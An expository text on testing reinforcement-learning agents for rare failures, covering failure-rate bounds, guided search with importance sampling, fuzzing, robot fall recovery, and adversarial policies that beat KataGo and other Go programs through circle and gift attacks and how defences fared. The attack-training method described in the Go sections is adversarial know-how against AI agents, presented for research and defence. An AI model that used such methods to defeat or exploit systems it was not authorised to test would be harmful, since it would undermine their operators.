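Two agents can have the same low return for different reasons. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) searches for mazes that produce a wide range of behaviour, measured for example by how much of the maze the agent explores and how often it revisits a square. In some of these mazes the agent gets stuck in a small area, while in others it passes through several areas repeatedly without reaching the goal.

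### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
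|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

At one minute per run, three million runs would take almost six years on one machine. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 million runs to support the same claim.

The bound holds only if the test conditions come from the same distribution as the conditions of use, and it limits only the average failure rate over that distribution. An agent could fail every time on a maze that turns up once in ten million draws and still have an average failure rate well below one in a million.

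As with the van's test drives, a sample that misses rare failures gives a misleading average. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a company for which the cost of one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. A car that crashes twice every 100 million miles then has a negative expected return. But a million-mile test has a 98% chance of containing no crash, in which case its average return will be positive. To show with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once every 100 million miles, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash.

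### Learning where to look

Uesato and colleagues reduce the number of runs by predicting where an agent is likely to fail and testing it there. In one of their two simulated tasks, a car drives round a track whose shape depends on 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the other, a humanoid robot starts in some standing pose and has to stay upright. All the test conditions come from the task's usual distribution, so the agent can fail without anyone tampering with its sensors.

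The obvious way to build a predictor is to run the finished agent many times and learn from its failures. But the median humanoid agent fell only once in about 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 training runs. Repeating the entire training effort as a test would produce only two or three falls, which is too few to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often:

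1. During training, the program records each starting condition, how far training has progressed, how much random noise it is adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent fails.
2. It discards the earliest runs, in which the agent fails very frequently, and trains a neural network to predict failure from the rest.
3. To choose a test, it draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the normal distribution and calculates the predicted failure probability of each.
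4. It runs the finished agent in the condition with the highest prediction, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the agent fails.

The program picks tracks by how they rank, so the predictions don't have to match the finished agent's actual failure rate. If they were all a thousand times too high, the program would still pick the same tracks.

The table gives the expected number of runs before the first failure, as the median of five agents with the range in brackets.

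| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median humanoid agent, random testing would take 77 hours to find a fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall. After a shorter random test, evaluators could easily have concluded that the agent never falls.

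### From failures found to a failure rate

A guided search exaggerates how common failures are, because it deliberately looks for difficult conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, C_t$$

Here P(x) is the probability of condition x in normal use, Q(x) is its probability in the test, and C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise.

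Suppose one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, and a car crashes on 1% of those tracks and never on the others. Its crash rate is then 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of including a crash. If a tester instead puts hairpins on half of the 10,000 tracks, the expected number of crashes is 50. Hairpins are 500 times as common in this test as in normal use, so the tester counts each crash as 1/500 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is then (50/500)/10,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

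Uesato and colleagues choose each condition with a probability proportional to its normal probability times the square root of its predicted failure probability. They prove that this minimizes the variance of the estimate if the predictions are correct. Conditions with lower predicted failure probabilities still appear in the test, but less often.

They then measured how many runs each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Importance sampling needed 750 runs for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. They had established the true rates separately with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs. The reduction in runs is smaller than in the search for a single failure, because an accurate rate requires a sample of every important kind of failure.

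The method also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. The guided estimate quickly identified the weaker versions and led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable. The last version was not always the best, because failure rates did not fall steadily as training continued. Few training runs contain such rare failures, so training does little to teach the agent to avoid them.

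### When the finished agent fails in a new way

The predictor can work only if earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a robot that has only just learned to run may fall at speeds its earlier versions never reached.

The estimate can then be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose 1% of tracks contain a bend that only the finished car fails on, and the predictor rates these tracks as so safe that the test samples them 1,000 times less often. A test of 10,000 runs then has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A crash on one of these tracks would count 1,000 times as much, so the estimate would be right on average over many repeated tests. But about nine tests in ten would miss these bends and report too low a failure rate.

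In the two simulated tasks, the comparison with millions of random runs showed that the predictor had missed little. A company testing a real car could not make that comparison, because the method is meant to avoid those runs. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help with failures that are too rare for random tests to find and unlike those in the predictor's training data.

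### Safe on familiar levels

An agent can also have a perfect record because it was tested on the levels it trained on. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on small grids, each containing a goal and one square of lava. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava, and got 0 if it timed out after 50 steps. The researchers treated a timeout as an acceptable failure and lava as a catastrophe. Standard agents that played near-optimally on 1,000 training grids still did not reliably avoid the lava on new ones.

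Failure-free runs on the training grids, however many, are therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed on new grids. The 3/n bound applies if each run uses a new grid from the distribution the agent will face.

The average return also hides the difference between the two kinds of failure. An agent that reaches the goal in 90% of grids and enters the lava in 10% has an average return of 0.8. An agent that never enters the lava, but reaches the goal in only 80% of grids and times out in the rest, has the same average return.

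Kenton and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's overestimate of a dangerous move had less influence. The other was a "blocker", a classifier trained to recognise and veto moves into lava. Both reduced catastrophes on new grids but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training grids, the blocker also lowered the share of grids the agent solved, possibly because it vetoed safe moves.

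Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. A jump can take about five steps to land and the agent cannot change course in mid-air, so the dangerous decision comes well before the catastrophe. OATML, the Oxford research group that did the work, suspects that averaging made things worse by mixing the plans of different networks from one step to the next. The reward may also have contributed, because the agent loses 5 points whether it times out or falls into lava.

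Disagreement between the networks was still useful as a warning. For agents trained on only 10 levels, it improved predictions of whether a catastrophe would happen on the next step. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. But by the last step before falling into lava, the agent is already in the air, so only outside help could save it.

### Fuzz testing in 2026

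Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, comes from software engineering. A program generates many inputs, often by making small changes to earlier ones, and records which cause a crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, and in CARLA, a car drives through a detailed simulation of a city. A fall, a collision or a failure to reach the destination in time could count as a crash. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated each test five times.

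| Method | How it chooses conditions | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | At random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Fast changes, guided by how sensitive the reward is | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for crashes with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual conditions with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
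| CureFuzz | Prefers unfamiliar situations | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing found more crashes than four of the five fuzzers on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it completed more runs in the time allowed. It also did well because these agents fail often. In preliminary tests on random conditions, their failure rates were 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%, each more than a thousand times the rate of the median humanoid in 2018. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which method would find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

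These counts also do not measure how often an agent fails in normal use. In CARLA, 15% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 6.6% of random tests, because MDPFuzz concentrates on difficult conditions. Estimating the normal rate from its results would require weights like those Uesato and colleagues used. Many of the crashes MDPFuzz found were also similar. In CARLA, they formed only 2 groups by behaviour, compared with about 6 for random testing and about 10 for G-Model.

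Kang and colleagues exclude impossible conditions by counting a crash only if a second, independently trained agent succeeds in the same condition. Like PAIRED's regret estimate, this check misses any winnable condition in which both agents fail. The maze experiments suggest that such shared failures may be common.

Kang and colleagues also retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the crashes. When they used QDFuzz's crashes, a new QDFuzz search found 42% fewer crashes, the largest improvement for any fuzzer tested on its own repairs. But MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes in the repaired agent than in the original. In 1,000 random conditions, the original agent failed 16 times and the repaired agent 19, including 15 conditions in which the original had succeeded. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, the smallest set, reduced the number of crashes found by every method, by between 2% and 80%.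 A repair therefore needs testing with methods other than the one that supplied the crashes.

A classifier that predicted crashes from 25 steps of behaviour was more than 95% accurate in most comparisons, and its false-alarm rate was usually below 1%. The crash examples were the last 25 steps before each crash, so some may have shown a robot that was already falling. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when failures are rare. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs and the classifier raises a false alarm in 0.24% of them, there are about 240 false alarms for every real failure.

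### What a failed search can show

A maze in which an agent fails on every attempt proves that the agent has a weakness, and anyone with the agent and the maze can repeat the test. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the agent is robust, because it may have missed them. In MountainCar, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz ran out of conditions to try within four hours, after finding about 1,050 crashes each, while MDPFuzz found more than five times as many in the full 12 hours. The starting conditions that led to crashes also hardly overlapped between methods, so the methods combined probably still missed many failures.

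Uesato and colleagues found a clearer example when they tried a simple search that reran every starting pose that had made a humanoid fall during training. One of the five agents didn't fall from any of these poses but still fell from others. It had learned to handle those particular poses but still had the underlying weakness.

A random test that finds no failures supports the 3/n bound on the average failure rate, but a guided search that finds none gives no comparable bound on the worst case. The search does not show how badly the agent would do in the conditions it skipped. Its result is stronger evidence if the same search has reliably found failures in similar agents known to have them. Even then, Kohli and colleagues point out, "no amount of testing can formally guarantee" how a system will behave.

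If there were few conditions and chance didn't affect the outcome, testing every condition would show whether an agent ever fails. There are too many possible mazes to test, so showing that an agent never fails in them would require a proof, like the certificates for Atari agents.

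## Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

Unlike a maze that is fixed in advance, an opponent can respond to what the agent does. If the opponent is itself a learning program, it can play the agent many thousands of times and repeat whatever worked. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues froze the policies of simulated humanoids that other researchers had trained for two-player contests, then trained new opponents to beat them. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker learned to lie on the ground and move its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over, rather than to block. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's movements from it.

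Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. It learns to beat one particular agent and need not be good at the game. The attackers of Atari agents could tamper with the agent's sensors, but an adversarial policy has to act within the rules like any other player. The humanoids were poor athletes by human standards, so they may have lost only because they lacked skill. Researchers could test this in Go, where the best programs are far better than any human.

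### Why Go should favour robustness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect Go programs to be robust. Their average play is so strong that they should make few exploitable mistakes. An attacker has at most 362 options per turn, one for each point and one for passing, whereas an attacker of an Atari agent can change every pixel. Go is also zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so even an ordinary training opponent has an incentive to punish mistakes.

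Go also doesn't force a choice between playing well on average and playing robustly. The player who moves second usually receives compensation that includes half a point, which rules out draws, so with perfect play each position is a win for one side or the other. A policy that never gives away a won position wins from there against any opponent. In a lost position, every move loses to a perfect opponent, so the policy can choose whichever move most often leads ordinary opponents into error. A single policy can therefore be best by both criteria, unlike either of the van's routes.

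The worst case in a zero-sum game has its own measure, called exploitability. Let R(π, π′) be the win rate of policy π against opponent π′, and let v be the highest win rate that any policy can guarantee against all opponents. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\pi'} R(\pi, \pi')$$

If both players take black equally often, v is 50%. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, and possibly more, because another opponent might beat it even more often.

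Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where a policy has zero exploitability. Other versions can fail to converge. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest policy cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever, and an opponent who knows its current choice can win every game. If the learner instead finds the best reply to the average of all its past policies, that average approaches playing each choice one third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

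In practice, a self-play network learns gradually from recent games against a near-copy of itself, rather than by calculating best replies or averaging over everything the program has ever played. It learns only about positions that arise in those games. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the mistake, so training does not correct it. Some researchers had still expected few such weaknesses at the top level, arguing that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players improve.

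### The circle

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. Its neural network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it explores. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

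They allowed the attacker to run KataGo's network on any position but not to read its weights. Training worked as follows:

1. A much smaller network, starting from random weights, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It starts against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions, and later to versions that search more.

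The first weakness found this way was almost a technicality. The attacker left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, induced KataGo to pass too early, and then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

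A new attacker trained against the patched program found a weakness that was harder to fix. The attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones but still rates its chance of winning as high, even many moves after the loss has become irreversible. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimates this chance at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the capture.

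| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker beats KataGo, but it is a very weak Go player and human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so the attacker, KataGo and the amateurs form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Such cycles were supposed to be rare at this level of play. The amateurs' wins also show that the training did not simply produce a stronger Go program.

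Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and a player that loses to amateurs would ordinarily have no chance against either program. The attack worked much better when people used it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

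KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. Its excellent average record accurately reflected its performance against the opponents it had met. Once the attack was public, any opponent could learn it, so the mix of opponents behind that average could change quickly.

### Robustness as a price

No one can give a worst-case guarantee against every possible opponent in Go, because the game has roughly 10¹⁷² states, far too many for anyone to compute perfect play. Wang and colleagues take it as certain that KataGo has weak spots. Probably every existing program would win almost no games against a perfect opponent, so the worst-case criterion would not separate good programs from bad ones. The certificates for Atari agents do not help either, because they depend on a numerical limit on how far an observation can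 change.

Tseng and colleagues therefore give three definitions of robustness, based on how an opponent wins and how many resources it needs to do so, rather than on whether it can win.

**Human robustness** concerns mistakes that a person would have avoided. The definition involves a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and can hand some of the program's moves to a human of ordinary skill, who lacks that knowledge. The program is not human-robust if the human would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. A program can still be human-robust if it loses to a much stronger program, because no human could have saved the game. In this respect the definition resembles environment regret, with a human in place of the best possible policy. It applies to a stated set of opponents, since one could always invent an opponent that resigns as soon as a human takes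 over.

**Training-compute robustness** is the cost of producing an opponent that wins:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} \{\, \text{training compute of } \pi' \;:\; \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

The opponent may use no more computation per move than π does. The original circle attack took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor of a standard type) and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. At that level of search and p = 0.03, KataGo's robustness was therefore at most 2,223 GPU-days. Only a successful attack that uses less computation can lower this upper bound. Experiments cannot establish a lower bound, because a method of attack that needs less computation may always exist.

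The measure also depends on what the attacker can obtain. Anyone can beat a program half the time by training an equally good one, so at p = 0.5 its robustness is never more than the resources used to train it. If the attacker can copy the weights, robustness at p = 0.5 is zero.

**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which a program's results improve as it searches more before each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with its rate of improvement against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the program needs more search to beat a weak attacker than to beat its own copy, it is poor at catching its mistakes by searching more.

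The second and third definitions limit the uncertainty set by the resources available to an attacker. A designer who adopts them no longer claims that the program is unbeatable, only that beating it takes more resources than a likely attacker would use.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a circle was already forming. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new variants. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

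Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, against the defended program. After another 1,155 GPU-days it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a circle. Tseng and colleagues continued the contest against two later versions of KataGo. In their summary of this defence, they report that retraining raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. They give no search budget for the 92%, but their detailed results do:

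| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's total compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Circle | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Circle | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Circle | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Circle | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Circle | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
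| May 2024 | Circle | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The share in the first row is 10% instead of the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues used a higher figure for KataGo's training compute.

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve circles, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's groups that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The mistake is only a few moves deep, so more search exposes it, and the attack works much less well at high visit counts than the circular attack does.

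In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest circle attack to the training data. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games, and that circle attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. The attacker in the last two rows of the table then won with a larger, oblong circle. The researchers trained it from the May 2023 attacker with 293 more GPU-days, 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

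### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mainly wanted to keep the program strong in normal games, so they devoted very little of its training to attacks. Tseng and colleagues devoted a larger share to them, starting from the undefended 2022 network. They had KataGo play 18% of its training games against the current attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle nine times.

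Given 256 visits, every defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, and it kept its defences against earlier attackers. But defenders rarely reached 100%, even against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

The final defender then faced attackers it had not trained on. One of them, trained by continuing the cycle for another half-round, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this attacker took 26% as much compute as training the defender, counting all nine rounds of attack. The last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total.

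The researchers trained another attacker from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to make circles, and never let it play the intermediate defenders. It still learned to make a circle, but a more complicated one that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. With 5% of the defender's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A third attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

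The circles from all these rounds look much alike to a human, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest. The program, however, seems to have learned each variant separately. It fails the test of human robustness because an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop any of these attacks virtually every time.

The defence also reduced KataGo's strength in ordinary play. In games at 4,096 visits each, the undefended network from 2022 beat the final defender 66% of the time, a gap of about 115 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. According to an estimate on KataGo's training page, doubling the program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points, so the defence weakened KataGo less than halving its speed would. A network of limited size and training can evidently face a trade-off between resisting these attacks and playing well in ordinary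 games, though a perfect player would not.

### A different kind of network

All the programs that had lost to the circle probably used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer combines each point with its near neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. In a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, a single layer can combine each point with every other point.

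Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program entirely on its own self-play games, using a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using a circle of stones. The transformer misevaluated circles even on an 11 × 11 board, where distance should matter less.

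This shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. We can infer little from it about how much compute an attack on a well-trained transformer would take. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and its attacker had 2,632 in total, more than four times as many. The attacker's retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training compute. For comparison, training a second transformer of equal strength would take 563 GPU-days, and it would win half its games against the first.

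A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers did better against the original attacker in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The games started from 24 positions in which a circle had already formed, and each position was played 30 times. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed network lost 24%. In ordinary play against four older KataGo networks, the mixed network won 61% of games, compared with 54% for the convolutional one. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and both of KataGo's earlier defences had also looked good against attackers that could not adapt.

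Convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining one, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions with large circles. But the convolutional network that lost 70% of its games to the circling attack had learned from a million games between strong human players. This suggests that networks learn little about large circles because such circles are rare in ordinary games, whether humans or programs play them.

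### What the defences bought

The defences stopped known attacks with relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on attack, a ratio of 1 to 18. If the number of distinct attacks were small, a defender could eventually train against all of them. But each defence covers little beyond the attack that prompted it, and the attacker needs to find only one more that works.

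Defended programs are also harder to beat consistently. The circle attacker of late 2023 almost always built the same shape inside its circle, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer variants still worked. The attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97%. The compute needed for an attack had therefore risen by about two thirds. As a share of the compute used to train KataGo, it had fallen slightly, from 10% to 9%, because KataGo's training compute had nearly doubled. The absolute figure is more relevant to a defender worried about a hobbyist with one computer, while the relative figure is more informative about whether attackers keep pace as programs grow.

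Both figures assume that the attacker is trained from scratch. Someone who already has an earlier attacker only needs to retrain it, which took 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,098 for December 2023 and 293 for May 2024. These numbers should not be read as a trend, because Tseng and colleagues attribute the December 2023 attacker's slow progress to its drawn-out training schedule and an unlucky choice of circle. They do show that after a year and a half of defensive training, the next attack still did not require much compute.

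Adding search made attacks harder more reliably. Two of the three attackers of the nine-round defender almost stopped winning between 512 and 4,096 visits. Search also slows an attacker's training because every practice game takes longer. Training an attacker to win at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computation needed at 256. But the strongest attackers beat this defence as well. Every defended program needed more search to beat them than to beat a copy of itself, although the copy is a far better player. By that standard, none of the programs has strong inference-compute robustness.

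All these attacks rely on unlimited practice against a program that has stopped learning. A program that kept learning while an attacker practised against it would be harder to target, and Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defences of this kind. Keeping a program private offers limited protection, because an attacker can practise on a public program and use the same strategy against others, as the Go expert did. Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a whole population of strategies or aim directly at a Nash equilibrium. One such method has reached a high level in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go. Nobody has yet shown that these methods remove the circle weakness from a superhuman Go program.

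### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions, warns that training on certain blind spots continued through 2025, so a network from late 2024 may lack fixes for them. It also warns that a small network with six residual blocks, each a short stack of layers, has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak with very large groups. Neural networks in Go generally have this weakness to some extent.

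KataGo's training page lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, and the second became its highest-rated. Later in 2026 the project released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from a company that analyses Go games for players, reports that these networks analyse games significantly better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often.

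These are improvements in average play. The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network known to have been tested in published work against a freshly trained attacker, and it lost most of its games. No published attack on the 2026 networks is known, but KataGo also went about three years without a known attack before 2022. The earlier experiments with transformers do not establish how the new networks would fare, because one program had very little training and the other faced only an old attacker.

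## Robots recovering from errors

A physical robot can often carry on after an error, for example by getting up after a fall or picking up a cup it has dropped. A policy that makes many errors can therefore still earn a high return, even in the worst case, if it recovers quickly. In most of the tests described so far, however, a fall or a crash ended the run, and a Go program has usually lost the game once its ring of stones has been captured.

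### Measuring recovery

To test recovery, engineers put the robot in a disturbed state x, such as lying on its side, and then run its policy π. The recovery rate ρ(π, x) is the probability that π completes the task from x within a time limit. The recovery time is how long the robot takes to return to normal operation, and the recovery cost is the energy it uses or the reward it loses during that time.

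The recovery rate has an average-case and a worst-case version:

$$\rho_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \sum_{x} d(x)\,\rho(\pi,x) \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{x \in X} \rho(\pi,x)$$

Here d(x) is the share of errors that leave the robot in state x, and X is a set of disturbed states. The average is the policy's recovery rate over typical errors, and the minimum is its rate from the state in X where it recovers least often. If X contains a state from which no policy could recover, such as lying with a broken leg, every policy has a worst-case recovery rate of zero, which is the same problem as in the van example when both roads were closed.

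Engineers also have to decide what counts as recovery. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that it should include resuming the task, not only standing up again. Researchers usually average recovery time and resource use over successful attempts alone, so a policy that recovers only from easy positions can look fast and efficient.

### Letting the walking robot get up

The walking robot in the earlier example stayed down after its first fall. Suppose it can now get up with probability q at each step, and earns nothing while it is down. Let F be its return from always walking fast when it starts upright, and D its return when it starts on the ground:

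$$F = 2 + 0.95\,[(1-p)F + pD] \qquad\qquad D = 0.95\,[qF + (1-q)D]$$

At q = 0.5, D is about 90% of F, so a robot that falls loses about a tenth of its future return instead of all of it.

| Chance of getting up per step | Fast, p = 0.01 | Fast, p = 0.10 | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 13.8 | 20 |
| 0.047 | 36.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 33.9 | 20 |

At q = 0.5, walking fast is better for every fall probability in the set, so the average-case and worst-case criteria agree. Walking fast is already as good as walking slowly, even at p = 0.10, when q is only 0.047 and the robot spends about 21 steps on the ground after each fall. Discounting favors walking fast because a robot that starts upright collects its reward before it falls. Under the long-run average reward, walking fast is better only if the robot spends more time standing than lying, so q has to exceed 0.10.

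If the robot can recover from falls, its landing position also matters. Suppose it can never get up from 5% of its falls, and gets up from the rest with probability 0.5 per step. If the landing position is random, walking fast has a return of 31.6 at p = 0.10, still much better than walking slowly. If the landing position is instead always the worst possible, the robot cannot get up from any fall, the return from walking fast drops back to 13.8, and walking slowly is better. The two criteria therefore favor different speeds again once the designers treat the landing position as part of the worst case.

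### Getting up from a fall

In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), researchers tested a learned fall-recovery policy on ANYmal, a real four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They placed it on the ground in nine random positions, and it righted itself every time. Nine successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a policy that failed 28% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing them.

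Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019), in *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same kind of robot much more thoroughly. They trained one network to turn the robot upright, one to stand it up and one to walk, then a fourth to choose among the three at each moment. They did all the training in simulation, where they created fallen states for the self-righting network by dropping the robot from half a metre with its joints in random positions.

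The real robot recovered from all but three of more than 100 falls. It failed when a joint had turned through a full revolution or more, which had hardly ever happened in training. Its average recovery rate was above 97%, but it seems to have had little chance of recovering from those joint positions. Lee and colleagues thought such positions were very unlikely after an ordinary fall and easy to correct for in software. They tested only on flat ground and expected the controller to fail on steep or rough terrain.

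Two-legged robots have since also learned to get up. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for a 64.5 kg humanoid to walk, run, get up and resume its commanded motion. They compared it with two other get-up methods in simulation, starting each from the same 1,000 random fallen positions. The times and energies are means over successful attempts.

| Method | Recovery rate | Time | Mechanical work |
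|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 99.9% | 1.57 s | 10.7 kJ |
| ReLoco | 98.3% | 2.02 s | 3.1 kJ |
| Tracker that copies one get-up motion | 49.7% | 2.93 s | 1.8 kJ |

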